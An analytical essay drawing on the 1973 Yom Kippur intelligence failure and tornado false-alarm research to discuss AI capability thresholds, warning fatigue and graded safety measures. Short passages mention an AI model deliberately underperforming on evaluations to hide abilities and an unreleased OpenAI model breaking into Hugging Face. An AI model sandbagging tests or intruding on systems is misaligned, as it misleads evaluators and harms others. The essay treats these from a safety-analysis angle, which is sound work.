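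The assumption came from good sources and had once described Egyptian thinking well. But during 1972 President Anwar Sadat settled on a smaller war that didn't require bombing Israeli airfields. Egypt would take a strip of land across the canal and hold it under the cover of anti-aircraft missiles to force negotiations over the rest.

Together, the two parts worked as an all-of rule. Analysts would expect war only if the armies were ready and Egypt also had the long-range weapons. They assumed that Egypt would not attack without those weapons and that Syria would not attack without Egypt. They could therefore dismiss the threat from a Syrian army on the edge of the Golan Heights because Egypt lacked the weapons.

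A rule like this can make the rest of the evidence almost irrelevant. Suppose, with invented numbers, that analysts had put the chance of an imminent attack without long-range weapons at 2 percent, and that the build-up at the borders and the sudden departure of Soviet families were independent signs, each ten times as likely if an attack was coming. Together, the two signs would raise the probability to 67 percent. If analysts had started at 0.1 percent, the signs would still raise it to 9 percent, enough to justify acting if a miss is twenty times as bad as a false alarm. If they had started at zero, no amount of evidence would raise it. The effect of the warnings therefore depended heavily on whether analysts thought the conception was probably true or treated it as certain.

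### Two war scares that passed

An earlier warning had left the conception intact. In November 1972, sources of the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence agency, reported that Sadat had ordered the army to open fire at the end of December. Israel State Archives' *December 1972* recounts that, at a meeting Prime Minister Golda Meir called on 1 December, Zeira put the chance that Egypt would try to cross the canal at "close to zero". The chief of staff, Lieutenant General David Elazar, accepted the estimate but wanted to prepare anyway, because he thought Sadat capable of illogical acts. Two days later Meir told the cabinet that war wasn't logical and shouldn't happen, "but it might". In the following weeks, Israel learned that Sadat had put the plan aside.

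On 24 April 1973, Zeira told ministers that authorised sources expected Egypt and Syria to attack within a month. He said an Egyptian attack in May was unlikely because Egypt had no chance of winning. The Jerusalem Post's *IDF releases Yom Kippur War archives giving insight into decision making* quotes Meir's reply that Israel's neighbours "do not always do logical things". Elazar and the defence minister, Moshe Dayan, overrode Zeira's doubts and prepared the army for war in an alert known as Blue-White, but no attack came.

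Accounts differ on how the alert hurt Israel. *We Will be Two Ismails*, a study of Soviet and Egyptian planning, calls it costly. Ynet's *Despite opening fiasco, Yom Kippur War ended in an overwhelming military victory* argues that the alert weakened the army and failed the political leaders. The alert also strengthened the standing of the man who had called war unlikely.

Whether it was a false alarm is disputed. In the usual Israeli account, Egypt and Syria were about to attack, and Israel's measures, including a partial call-up of reservists, deterred them. US Secretary of State Henry Kissinger instead claimed credit for getting the Soviet Union to make Sadat wait until after a summit in June. *We Will be Two Ismails* rejects that claim too, citing evidence that Egypt and Syria had already fixed the timing of the October offensive.

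*The Collapse of the Israeli Intelligence's Conception* (Gelber, 2013) disputes even the premise that Israel reacted to an imminent attack. Minutes from the time show that the government and General Staff did not expect war soon, and that the army had called up the reservists for an Independence Day parade in Jerusalem. If so, the call-up did not deter an attack, and its cost should not be attributed to the alarm. The minutes are better evidence of Israeli leaders' beliefs than later memories are, so the claim of deterrence looks doubtful, though the minutes can't show what Sadat intended.

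Gelber also reports that Libyan Mirage and Iraqi Hunter aircraft reached Egypt in April, meeting the conception's own condition about air power. Israeli leaders noticed, and the government ordered the army to prepare for war by the end of the summer. But in late September and early October, the army ignored the order, and analysts went back to treating Egypt as unready.

Zeira's success in May was also a weak test of his judgement. Someone who predicted peace every month, without looking at any evidence, would have been right in December and in May as well. The Algemeiner's *Golda Meir* (2020) nevertheless finds that the spring strengthened a related belief, that the Arab states were too afraid of Israel to attack. (Whether false alarms generally make people ignore later warnings is a separate question, on which there are experiments.)

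### How analysts explained the evidence away

By the first week of October, each sign of war had an innocent explanation.

| Evidence | How analysts explained or treated it |
|---|---|
| King Hussein of Jordan warned Meir, September | Military intelligence mostly doubted him |
| Syria massed its army opposite the Golan Heights | Defence against Israel, or a show of strength after losing aircraft in mid-September |
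| Egypt massed an unprecedented force at the canal | The exercise "Tahrir 41", which began on 1 October |
| Soviet advisers and families left both countries, 4–5 October | Possibly a quarrel between Moscow and its allies |

Some of the reasons for discounting the warnings were reasonable. Brookings' *Enigma* notes that exactly what Hussein said is still disputed, so his warning may have been less explicit than later accounts suggest. Ynet recounts that Meir's assessment meeting on 3 October, after she returned from abroad, led to a low estimate of the risk of war, and his warning was disregarded as a result. The Cairo Review (2023) adds that the army's Egypt experts openly disdained the Mossad's human sources.

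Egypt's exercise was a poor reason for Israel to feel reassured, because an attack could begin as an exercise. Israel had an earlier report that a war might develop out of a large Egyptian exercise. Military intelligence knew of similar earlier exercises, but none had involved a force this large, so the resemblance should have been only slightly reassuring.

Zeira called the Soviet departure the most problematic and serious of the signs, but he still did not expect Egypt and Syria to attack. Each innocent explanation might have been plausible alone, but all of them had to be true at once. Analysts never seem to have asked how likely that was, perhaps because they had already ruled out an attack on the basis of the missing weapons.

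*US Secretary of State Henry Kissinger on the Yom Kippur War* (Shalom, 2023) describes a State Department meeting on 23 October that reviewed the American estimates that war was unlikely. These had relied heavily on Israel's estimates, so they did not independently confirm them.

### The listening devices that leaders thought were on

Israel had a way to check the conception, and its leaders believed they were using it. Israel Hayom's *The 'ears of the country' weren't listening*, written 40 years after the war, describes battery-powered devices that Israel had planted on Egyptian communication lines. People who knew of them called them the "insurance policy". In May, the devices had indicated that an Egyptian exercise was only an exercise, which convinced commanders that they would get at least 48 hours' notice of a war from the devices.

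That conclusion didn't follow. The devices had correctly indicated that no attack was coming, which is some evidence of specificity, but nobody had seen them detect an attack, so their sensitivity was unknown.

After the Egyptians found other Israeli equipment that summer, Israel used the devices only intermittently, for fear of losing them. Only Zeira could order them switched on. In the week before the war, several subordinates asked him to do so, and he refused. Elazar later recalled asking whether all the sources were in use and being told that they were. On the morning of Friday 5 October, Dayan asked Zeira whether there was anything unusual on the Egyptian lines, and Zeira answered, "Totally quiet."

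There are two accounts of what that answer meant. Yossi Langotsky, who commanded the technical unit responsible, says that Zeira had allowed only a technical check overnight and that the devices had been off for at least three hours when he spoke. Zeira says he has a document proving that they ran for more than nine hours, until 11 a.m. on Friday, and picked up nothing of value. The historian Yigal Kipnis agrees with Zeira that this was real use rather than a test. But in neither account were the devices running from Monday to Wednesday, when leaders believed they were on, so their silence on those days was not evidence against war. Israel's leaders unknowingly treated it as such, whereas nuclear reactor engineers count a dead channel as a vote to shut down.

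It is less clear what the devices would have picked up. Kipnis says Egypt delivered the final attack order on paper, by hand, because it knew Israel was listening. Noam Shapira, an intelligence officer who worked on Egyptian signals, thinks the devices would have added nothing new. Another officer, Uri Naaman, recalls that they did confirm the preparations once Israel fully activated them, a few hours before the war. Activating them earlier might therefore have helped, but probably wouldn't have produced certainty. Telling Elazar that the devices were off would have had no downside and would have removed a false reason for confidence.

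### From Friday afternoon to the first shots

At 4:45 p.m. on Friday, about 21 hours before the attack, military intelligence received a message explaining the Soviet departure. According to Gross, it said that Syria had told the Soviets they had to leave because Egypt and Syria intended to go to war with Israel. Military intelligence held it back for more than ten hours. An officer recalled hearing that Zeira had ordered the delay. Zeira did not remember doing so, but suggested that the message had seemed to add nothing to the existing assessment and that he might have been hoping for better messages.

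That night, the head of the Mossad, Zvi Zamir, met Ashraf Marwan in London. Marwan, a son-in-law of Egypt's former president and an adviser to Sadat, had been an Israeli source for years. Marwan put the chance of an attack the next day at 99 percent, leaving 1 percent for a last-minute change of mind. The translated report in Israel State Archives' *The fateful telegram to Yisrael Lior* directly contradicts the conception. Egypt planned to advance only about ten kilometres, under missile cover. Its new medium-range missiles were not yet operational and would play no part. When Zamir asked about the logic of starting a war then, Marwan agreed that it made no sense.

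The second half of the conception was correct, since Syria attacked together with Egypt. Analysts were also right that Egypt's new missiles weren't ready, but they wrongly assumed that Egypt wouldn't fight without such weapons.

According to the Israel State Archives' *War with Egypt and Syria breaks out*, Meir's military secretary woke her with the warning at 3:50 the next morning. At 8:05, Elazar asked for an extensive call-up, while Dayan wanted a partial one. Meir sided with Elazar on the call-up but rejected a pre-emptive air strike because Israel would need American support. Mobilisation began around 9 a.m., according to Jewish Virtual Library's *The 1973 Yom Kippur War*.

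Marwan had said the attack would come towards evening, and Israeli commanders prepared for 6 p.m. The attack began at about 2 p.m., when the first reservists were just reaching their bases. Mobilisation had been under way for roughly five hours, about a tenth of the notice leaders had counted on.

### What the Agranat Commission found

The Agranat Commission gave three reasons for the intelligence failure. Analysts clung to a conception that was already obsolete. Zeira had assured the army, without grounds, that he would always give enough warning for an orderly call-up. His branch had received numerous warnings but attributed them to a Syrian defensive deployment and an Egyptian exercise.

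The commission's criticism of Elazar is more useful for deciding how to act on mixed evidence. It held that he should have recommended a partial call-up at the start of the week, to keep Israeli forces in proportion to those facing them, and an extensive one by Friday morning, even if Egypt's and Syria's intentions were still unclear. The commission thus treated the size and readiness of the opposing armies as enough to justify precautions.

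An advocate of calling up the reserves made nearly this argument before the war. Jewish Virtual Library's *The Yom Kippur War* quotes him as saying that if he was wrong, Israel would have wasted money and spoiled people's holidays, but if he was right and the reserves stayed at home, "we will face disaster".

Shmuel Even, in INSS's *Forty-Five Years Since the Yom Kippur War*, credits Elazar with putting the regular army on high alert and reinforcing the front lines on 5 October, despite the low estimate of the likelihood of war. But neither Elazar nor Dayan saw how hard it would be for the regular forces to hold until the reservists arrived. The commission found that the army had no detailed plan for that situation because it had relied on Zeira's promise.

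The commission recommended removing Elazar, Zeira and Zeira's head of research. It was much less harsh on the ministers, partly because it had considered only their direct responsibility. It decided that Dayan had not been obliged to go beyond his advisers' recommendations, and it praised Meir for ordering the call-up on Saturday, but both resigned anyway. The commission also blamed the government's reliance on military intelligence alone to assess the evidence, a weakness that Israel later tried to correct.

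Zeira has never accepted the main charge. He told the commission that he had promised to warn of preparations for war, but never to foresee "intentions", which he thought were at least as much the government's job to judge. His defense has some merit, since Elazar could see the preparations for himself. But Zeira had also repeatedly told the same people that war was unlikely.

### One officer, a shared belief or Egyptian deception?

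Uri Bar-Joseph, a scholar at the University of Haifa, has made the most detailed case against Zeira. *The "Special Means of Collection"* (Bar-Joseph, 2013) argues that confusion over the listening devices explains why Israel failed to mobilise despite having so much information. Leaders waited because they were certain they would have 48 hours' notice. In Israel Hayom, Bar-Joseph goes further and calls Zeira's failure to correct them "calculated".

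Other evidence supports the view that one officer mattered a great deal. By 5 October, five of the six senior analysts working on Egypt and Syria thought war was certain or highly likely. Military intelligence sent out a review that day that listed the preparations at length but rated the probability of war "low". Its readers didn't know that most of the specialists disagreed.

But Zeira had held the post for only a year, and the commission found that the conception predated him. Ephraim Lapid, then a deputy head of intelligence collection, recalls that even in meetings where people could speak freely, nobody raised a hand when asked whether they disagreed. Gilboa, in *Crucial Warning Goes Unheeded*, plays down the listening devices and blames an "entrenched conception" and too little discussion between the head of intelligence and the chief of staff. Kipnis puts more of the blame on Dayan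 and Meir, who expected Sadat to try secret diplomacy first and did not want a war weeks before an election. *Bringing Politics Back In* (2024) makes a related argument about leaders' priorities before the Hamas attack of October 2023.

Egypt also worked hard to mislead Israel, as Geller describes in *Israel Military Intelligence*. Geller notes that Sadat had threatened war so often that he seemed to be crying wolf. A later army investigation, cited by The Algemeiner, found that Egypt and Syria knew how heavily Israel relied on the belief that they feared it, and fed it false reports of that fear. Some Israelis suspect that Marwan was a double agent and part of the deception, but his final warning set off the call-up, which is some evidence against this.

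The shared belief probably explains more than Egypt's deception or Zeira's conduct. Egypt could not hide its army, so its deception succeeded only because Israeli analysts already had a reason to accept the innocent explanation. Zeira's conduct made the last days much worse, but a more open officer could have gained only limited time by then. Passing on Friday afternoon's message at once would have roughly doubled the warning to 21 hours, still less than half of what the plans required. A timely call-up had to begin earlier in the week, while the evidence was still ambiguous, and Elazar could have asked for one without Zeira's agreement. Bar-Joseph's best reply, which nobody can test, is that Elazar might have asked if he had known the devices were off.

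### When an AI rule-out rests on one missing ability

Like the conception, Google DeepMind's 2025 case that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming relied on a missing ability. Such an argument can fail even if every test result is correct, because the model may not need that ability to cause harm. The outside reviewers raised this objection about stealth.

If a model can't teach novices to handle cell cultures, its developer may be right that it can't help novices make a biological weapon. But it might still help a trained technician who lacks only the design knowledge. The technician wouldn't need the lessons, just as Sadat didn't need long-range bombers for a war limited to ten kilometres. The developer should therefore ask who could cause harm without those lessons, and ask again when models or attackers change. It should also decide in advance what it will do once the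 model can teach these skills, since Israel's leaders saw their own condition met in April and had dropped the matter by October.

The comparison with AI is weak in several places. The conception was a claim about what Egypt's leaders would choose to do, and they could change their minds without acquiring new weapons. A new strategy doesn't give a model an ability it lacks, although an attacker might find a way to use the model that doesn't require that ability. Egypt also knew what Israel believed and exploited it. An AI model could do something similar only if it understood the tests and deliberately underperformed. Evaluators can run experiments to look for this, which Israel could not do with Sadat.

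Some harms are impossible without a particular ability, and strong evidence that a model lacks that ability should outweigh any number of positive results elsewhere. The failure of 1973 doesn't discredit this reasoning, but it suggests testing whether the ability is necessary as rigorously as whether the model lacks it. Israeli intelligence put far more effort into tracking Egypt's weapons than into asking whether Sadat would fight without the ones Egypt lacked.

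## Do false alarms make people ignore later warnings?

A developer that triggers its safety measures on mixed evidence will sometimes be wrong, and staff, officials and the public may then take its next warning less seriously. This cry-wolf effect appears fairly reliably in laboratory experiments, but studies of real disasters differ on how large it is, or whether it exists at all.

The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz did much of the early work by threatening volunteers with an electric shock and then cancelling it. In the experiments described in *Cry Wolf* (1984), three successive warnings over three minutes announced the shock. Breznitz measured the volunteers' fear and, in some experiments, let them protect themselves at any point before the shock was due. Cancelled threats weakened the response to later ones, an effect Breznitz considered relatively strong and reliable. Most of the volunteers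 who protected themselves did so as soon as the first warning began. If people decide that quickly outside the laboratory, lost credibility would mainly affect how they respond to the earliest warning, which is usually the least certain.

These volunteers could get information only from the experimenter. Someone who hears a tornado siren can look at the sky, turn on the television or ask a neighbour, and has far more to lose.

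### Tornado warnings

About three quarters of US tornado warnings are false alarms, meaning no tornado appears in the warned area while the warning is in effect. This share, called the false alarm ratio, varies from place to place, so researchers can check whether people respond less where more warnings are false.

*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared casualties from US tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 in areas with different false alarm ratios, meaning the share of tornado warnings that no tornado followed. Where the ratio was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths from an otherwise similar tornado were 12 to 29 percent higher and expected injuries were 14 to 32 percent higher. However, casualty records don't show who heard a warning and ignored it. Areas with many false alarms might also have deadlier tornadoes for other reasons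 that the analysis didn't capture.

For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor, Nagele and colleagues telephoned 804 people after 17 weather events between 2008 and 2010, within a month of each event, and asked what they had done. The study estimated that people in counties with a false alarm ratio ten percentage points higher had about 18 percent lower odds of taking any protective action, and about 39 percent lower odds of sheltering rather than doing nothing.

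Yet people had little idea how often the warnings were false. Almost two thirds rated false alarms at 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale of frequency, although more than half the warnings were false in most of their areas. Their impression of how often warnings were false didn't significantly predict what they did. If false alarms do make people less responsive, it's apparently not because they keep track of them. A few counties with unusual storms or habits could also have produced the pattern, since the 804 people lived in only 17 counties. Only 11 percent of the households in the sample took part.

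Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect*, surveyed 4,162 adults online in 12 southeastern states and found that a county's actual false alarm ratio did not predict whether people reported acting on a warning. The published standard errors are consistent with the odds of acting falling by at most about 6 percent for each ten-point increase in the ratio, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the difference from the 2015 study. People who thought false alarms were more common reported slightly more protective action, with odds about 8 percent higher for each ten-point increase in the ratio they perceived.

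### Why the tornado studies disagree

Part of the answer may be where the studies were done. In the counties that Lim and colleagues surveyed, the average false-alarm ratio was about 87 percent, and roughly 30 percent of respondents lived where every recent warning had been false. People used to mostly false alarms may hardly notice a few more. The surveys also relied on people's memory of a tornado that might have happened long before, whereas Trainor and colleagues called within weeks.

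Differences in how closely people follow warnings could explain the odd result that Lim and colleagues found about perceived false alarms. Someone who pays close attention to warnings will notice more of the false ones and will also be more likely to take shelter. This would produce the same pattern even if false alarms discouraged everyone a little.

People's own accounts of their reactions are also mixed. In the southeastern surveys, 58 percent of respondents expected to be more likely to listen to future warnings and follow directions after a false alarm, but 44 percent expected to be more critical of future warnings. These answers are compatible, because a person can take a warning seriously and still want to check it. Respondents also reported much more relief and gratitude after a false alarm than during a warning, and no significant increase in anger.

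This evidence best fits a modest effect that varies between places. Trainor and colleagues list earlier studies of hurricanes and floods that found no effect, so the large estimate from casualty records is probably not typical of all hazards. Lim and colleagues advise forecasters to issue a tornado warning when in doubt. That seems reasonable for an occasional close call, but a survey at one point in time can't show what would happen if forecasters warned much more often.

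Reducing false alarms can also leave people with less warning. Simmons and Sutter estimated that false alarms and the amount of advance notice affected casualties about equally, so the weather service couldn't save lives simply by giving up advance notice to reduce false alarms, or the reverse. Forecasters have since raised their threshold for issuing a warning. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reports that they now miss more tornadoes as a result. Simmons still sees merit in the change.

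### Probabilities and bare instructions

Experiments can vary the number of false alarms separately from the wording of a warning. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, had students manage a town's roads through 60 winter nights. Salting cost $1,000 a night, and leaving the roads bare cost $5,000 if they froze, so salting was worth it whenever the chance of freezing was at least 20 percent. A computerised aid recommended whether to salt, and the researchers varied how cautious it was. At the most cautious setting, it recommended salt on 56 of the 60 nights and was wrong on 38 of them. At the least cautious, it recommended salt on 15 nights and was wrong on 8, but it missed 11 of the 18 nights when the temperature fell below freezing.

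Very frequent false alarms led to worse decisions, but reducing them slightly, from 64 to 60 percent of the recommendations, made no significant difference. Telling students the probability of freezing helped more, and it also made them more likely to follow the advice. With the aid at its best setting, adding the probability cut the average expected cost from about $1,050 to $991 a night. Someone who followed every recommendation would have had an expected cost of $920.

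Students trusted the least cautious aid more than the most cautious one, but their decisions matched its advice no more closely than unaided students' decisions would have by chance. A warning system can therefore become more trusted while becoming less useful, so a developer shouldn't judge a trigger only by whether people trust it.

Bolton and Katok's *Cry Wolf or Equivocate* (2018) found a similar advantage for probabilities in a simpler game. In each of 100 rounds, 240 students either paid to avoid a possible loss of 100 tokens or took the risk. In the version shown below, protection cost 75 tokens, so it was worth buying only if the loss was more than 75 percent likely. Some students saw the probability of a loss, some saw only a recommendation based on it, some saw both, and some knew only that losses happened half the time on average.

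| What students saw | Paid when paying was better | Took the risk when that was better |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run average only | 22% | 77% |
| Recommendation | 62% | 86% |
| Probability | 88% | 81% |
| Both | 82% | 83% |

A bare recommendation worked well when students would probably have done the same thing anyway, but much less well when following it meant paying for protection they wouldn't normally have bought, as a developer must when a trigger is met.

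Students became less willing to depart from their usual choice after forecasts turned out wrong, whether these were false alarms or misses. With other factors held constant, each earlier wrong forecast lowered the odds that students would depart from that choice by about 5 percent if they saw a probability and about 9 percent if they saw only a recommendation. Students who see a probability are told in advance that the loss may not happen, so one round without a loss does less to discredit the forecast.

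Explaining how a recommendation was reached was no substitute for stating the probability behind it. In a follow-up with 118 students, Bolton and Katok told some of them exactly how the recommendation followed from the probability, but seeing the probability still made the main difference. In an earlier version of the salting task, explaining why the advice would give better results in the long run had no effect on decisions or trust. A developer that publishes its procedure for deciding when a trigger fires should therefore also publish how likely it thinks it is that the dangerous capability is present.

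### Ignoring an alarm and distrusting silence

Researchers who study alarms in aircraft and hospitals distinguish two kinds of trust. Compliance means acting when an alarm sounds, and reliance means carrying on without checking when it is silent. False alarms mainly reduce compliance, and missed events mainly reduce reliance, though each can affect both. A nurse whose monitor often beeps because of a loose sensor may respond more slowly to the next beep but still trust the monitor to beep if the patient's heart stops. A pilot whose warning system once missed a fault may still respond to every alarm but also keep checking the instruments between alarms, which leaves less attention for flying.

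The distinction matters for AI because people also act on the fact that a trigger hasn't fired. Raising the threshold might keep people willing to act when the trigger fires, but a serious miss would give them reason to doubt every model that the same tests had cleared. Lim and colleagues cite research in which both missed tornadoes and false alarms lowered trust in the weather service.

Ignoring some alarms can also be sensible. Lim and colleagues describe experiments in which people responded to alarms roughly in proportion to how reliable they thought the alarms were. If three quarters of the alarms are false, people have good reason to doubt the next one. But a 25 percent chance of danger may still be high enough to act on, depending on how much harm would come from a false alarm or a missed danger.

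People are less likely to ignore alarms they can check. In four laboratory experiments, most participants ignored many alarms when no more than half were valid. Having information to check each alarm greatly reduced this effect, even when checking took effort. But a heavy workload from other tasks also affected how people responded. In the last days before a release, an evaluation team may have the full results but no time to read them.

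### Making false alarms easier to tolerate

People distinguish a reasonable warning that didn't come true from one that nobody should have given. When Trainor and colleagues asked respondents to define a false alarm, 41 percent described a justified warning of something that didn't happen, while 35 percent described a warning without good cause. Some in the second group thought the forecasters had lied. The weather service has no official way to explain that a warning proved false, or why, so people have to guess which kind it was.

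Explaining a near miss could change that guess. If a tornado formed and then weakened a mile outside town, the warning was much better than it seemed to people in town. Research on warning systems in cars found that drivers tolerated false alarms better when they could recognise the cause. The explanations that failed in the salting and token games described how the advice worked in general, but did not explain why a particular warning had proved wrong.

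Making the response less burdensome should help as well, though the evidence is thinner. In the token game, wrong forecasts did somewhat more damage when protection was expensive, but the comparison isn't clean. When protection was cheap, students normally bought it, so going without was the unusual choice. *The Time Cost of Tornado Warnings and the Savings with Storm-Based Warnings* gives an idea of how burdensome a response can be. From 1996 to 2004, when warnings covered whole counties, Americans spent an average of 234 million person-hours a year under them, worth $2.7 billion. Warnings that cover only the area in a storm's path reduce that time even if forecasters get no better at predicting tornadoes.

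Disasters that people have a long time to prepare for may produce a different kind of warning fatigue from those that strike quickly. *Warning Fatigue* (Mackie, 2013), a doctoral thesis on Australian bushfires, draws this distinction. Authorities warn about bushfires every year, but a major disaster happens only once every ten or twenty years. If repeated warnings simply wore people out, fatigue should rise over the fire season. Unexpectedly, it was highest at the start and then fell, according to the summary in Bushfire CRC's *Psychological preparedness for bushfires*. AI risks probably resemble bushfires more than tornadoes, because developers warn about them for years and nobody knows when, or whether, the worst will happen.

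A false alarm can also leave people anxious rather than complacent. In January 2018, a mistaken alert told people in Hawaii that a ballistic missile was on its way. UCI News reports that researchers analysed more than a million tweets by people who probably lived there and found that many remained anxious after officials had corrected the mistake.

### GPT-2 and the warnings of autumn 2026

Nobody appears to have measured whether false alarms about AI make people ignore later warnings. The episode usually cited as a false alarm is OpenAI's release of GPT-2, a text-writing model, in 2019. In February, OpenAI released only a small version because it feared that people would use the full model for fake news, impersonation and spam. It then released larger versions in stages, and had seen no strong evidence of misuse by the time it published the full model in November. Critics accused OpenAI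 of exaggerating the danger for publicity.

GPT-2's staged release is a poor test of whether false alarms make people ignore later warnings. OpenAI had warned only that misuse was possible, and nine months with little sign of it are weak evidence against that, especially since the largest version was unavailable for most of that time. No surveys compare how the same people responded to AI warnings before and after the release. Any damage the episode did was not enough to stop 16 developers from promising, at the Seoul summit five years later, to write safety frameworks.

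The warnings of autumn 2026 met a different kind of scepticism. Mowshowitz found METR's estimate of Anthropic's progress unsurprising, and Brinsa objected to the missing evidence, but neither said that earlier alarms had proved false. If missing evidence is the problem, letting more outsiders see the evidence might solve it, whereas issuing fewer warnings would not.

Unlike weather forecasters, AI developers also have a commercial motive to issue warnings, because a company that calls its model dangerously capable is telling customers and investors that the model is powerful. Anthropic declared in a document written for investors that it had met its threshold for automated research. People could reasonably distrust such a warning the first time they heard one, so a survey that found low trust in AI companies would not be evidence of a cry-wolf effect.

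### Who has to respond to an AI trigger?

Of a trigger's audiences, the experiments apply best to a developer's evaluation staff, who are most like the people in alarm research. They see many results, including false alarms that never become public, and can usually look at the data behind each one. They may also learn that a certain test often goes off for trivial reasons, which is useful to know but could lead them to dismiss a result that has a serious cause.

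Company leaders are closer to the students in the token game, since they must decide whether to pay for protection that they would normally go without. This is a reason to give them a probability as well as a recommendation. The comparison is limited, though, because the students played 100 rounds for a few dollars and saw the result of each one, while a chief executive may face a handful of such decisions and never find out whether the capability was present.

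Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, point out that the value of a warning depends on how many people comply with it. This also applies to the rules for combining three tests in the earlier worked example. The any-of rule caught more of the dangerous models than the two-of-three rule, but about 71 percent of its alarms were false, compared with 22 percent. If leaders acted on every two-of-three alarm but ignored about one in ten any-of alarms, the any-of rule would lose its advantage in catching dangerous models. A small cry-wolf effect could therefore cancel the benefit of a more sensitive trigger while leaving the developer with the extra false alarms.

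Governments receive fewer warnings than company staff and can rarely check them. An official who persuades a minister to act on a false alarm may also lose standing, a risk that a household sheltering for half an hour does not face. The Israeli alert of spring 1973 shows how a false alarm can strengthen the position of people who doubted the danger, though historians dispute whether that alert was false. Surveys of thousands of households are also poorly suited to studying how a false alarm affects one official's standing.

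Members of the public have no obvious way to respond to an AI warning that is equivalent to sheltering in a basement from a tornado. They can stop using a product, or support or oppose new laws, but the tornado studies didn't measure responses like these. Researchers could test how officials, engineers and voters react by showing them different records of past AI alarms, with and without probabilities, and asking what they would do about a new one. This would measure intentions rather than actions, but it would be better evidence than the GPT-2 case.

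### When crossing a threshold becomes routine

People can also start to ignore repeated warnings when every one is accurate. If models keep crossing thresholds and no visible harm follows, people may accept that each crossing happened but stop believing that it matters. This differs from a cry-wolf effect, in which people doubt that the warnings are true.

On several space shuttle flights before the Challenger disaster of January 1986, hot gas damaged the seals in the booster rockets. The design didn't allow for any such damage. These warnings were accurate, but each safe landing made it easier for managers to discount them and mistake the damage for an acceptable risk.

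People could also come to ignore AI ratings. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two days after giving it the company's first Critical rating. OpenAI had tightened its security in the weeks before, but an outsider who didn't know this might conclude that even the most serious rating changes nothing.

A lack of harm after a threshold is crossed doesn't show that the warning was wrong. In *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf*, villagers call a boy an alarmist because he warns of a 5 percent chance of a wolf and none appears. If his figure is right and the occasions are independent, there is about a 60 percent chance that no wolf will appear after any of ten such warnings. If the true chance of a wolf is only 1 percent each time, that probability rises to about 90 percent. Ten warnings without a wolf are therefore only weak evidence that he is exaggerating.

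When a model crosses a threshold, a developer can make its record easier to judge by stating how likely it thinks the dangerous capability is and what harm it would expect without the safeguards. It can later publish how many serious misuse attempts the safeguards blocked, and describe near misses. The break-in at Hugging Face by an unreleased OpenAI model belongs in such a record because it was a real intrusion that could have been much worse. Without this information, people can't tell whether a long run of crossings without harm means that the thresholds are too low or that the safeguards are working.

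## Should mixed evidence trigger partial measures?

Most of the decisions so far have been between applying a promised measure and doing nothing. A graded commitment adds intermediate responses. Weak or conflicting evidence triggers reversible measures that impose little burden, and strong or converging evidence triggers the more burdensome ones. A graded commitment must include a response for each level of evidence. The Institute for Security and Technology grades the evidence into six warning levels but leaves the detailed countermeasures for later.

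### Cheap measures and slow ones

The table sorts common measures roughly by how much they disrupt the developer.

| Measure | Main cost | Can the developer undo it? | Time to prepare |
|---|---|---|---|
| More testing | Staff time, or about $2 million for a large laboratory trial | Nothing to undo | Days to rerun a test, over a year for a large trial |
| Closer monitoring | Computing power, interrupted work | Yes | Weeks |
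| Restricted access | Lost sales, blocked legitimate users | Yes | Days, if a scheme for vetting users exists |
| Stronger security | Engineering work, slower research | Partly, but the money is gone | Weeks for isolated test environments, years for the best protection of model weights |
| Delayed release | Lost revenue and lead | Yes, but the lost time is gone | None |
| Halted training | Idle staff and chips, lost lead | Yes, but the lost time is gone | None |

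Even the less demanding measures use resources. In August 2026, OpenAI estimated that monitoring an activity took about 20 percent as much computing power as the activity itself.

The most burdensome measures aren't necessarily the slowest to prepare. A developer can halt training in an afternoon, but securing its model weights takes much longer. If it started with the least burdensome measure and worked its way up, it would begin the security work far too late. It can avoid this by splitting the security work into two steps. Weak evidence can justify the moderate expense of designing a secure computing cluster and hiring people to build it. Moving all research into the cluster slows everyone down, so that step can wait for stronger evidence.

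### A threshold for each measure

The earlier formula, under which a developer should act once the probability of danger exceeds F ÷ (F + M), also works for partial measures, with M as the loss that the measure would avert. Suppose the full measure causes a loss of 1 if the alarm is false and averts a loss of 20 if the danger is real. It is worth taking when the probability of danger exceeds 1 ÷ 21, or about 4.8 percent. A partial measure that causes a loss of 0.1 if the alarm is false and averts a loss of 10 if the danger is real is worth taking above 0.1 ÷ 10.1, or about 1 percent.

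In the worked example, one positive and two negative results from the three good tests gave a 4.2 percent probability of danger, which triggers only the partial measure.

Once a partial measure is available, the full measure has to do better than both the partial one and doing nothing. Going from partial to full adds a loss of 0.9 and averts a further loss of 10, so it is worthwhile when the probability is above 0.9 ÷ 10.9, or about 8.3 percent. The table gives the expected loss from each choice, with the best choice in the last column.

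| Probability of danger | Do nothing | Partial measure | Full measure | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.02 | 0.11 | 1.00 | Nothing |
| 4.2% | 0.84 | 0.52 | 0.96 | Partial |
| 6% | 1.20 | 0.69 | 0.94 | Partial |
| 61% | 12.2 | 6.1 | 0.39 | Full |

Over the 1,000 models in the worked example, the two-of-three rule did as much harm as 233 false alarms. If the developer also applies the partial measure whenever exactly one test is positive, the total harm falls to the equivalent of 159. The developer would impose the partial measure on about 219 harmless models, but each case would do a tenth as much harm as a false alarm.

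The result depends on the partial measure averting half the loss for a tenth of the cost. If it averted a loss of only 2, its threshold would be 0.1 ÷ 2.1, which is 4.8 percent again, and it would not be better than both alternatives at any probability. A partial measure is useful only if its share of the benefit is larger than its share of the cost. Nobody has measured the benefit of most real measures.

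A partial measure can also give the developer time to gather more evidence. Suppose the developer runs a fourth independent test, as accurate as the first three, while the partial measure is in force. A positive result would raise the probability from 4.2 to 26 percent, enough to trigger the full measure. A negative result would lower it to 0.97 percent, just low enough to lift the partial measure. About 13 percent of such tests would be positive, so in most cases the developer would have avoided a full measure that it didn't need.

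### Trusted access and small-scale pauses

Developers already use partial measures, most often by limiting who can use a model. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra despite its Critical rating for hacking, but the general version refuses much of the work that a skilled attacker would want. OpenAI planned to open the advanced functions first to a small group of testers, then to more people who defend computer systems through a programme called Daybreak Blue. It warned that its extra checks could also stop legitimate work, including defensive security.

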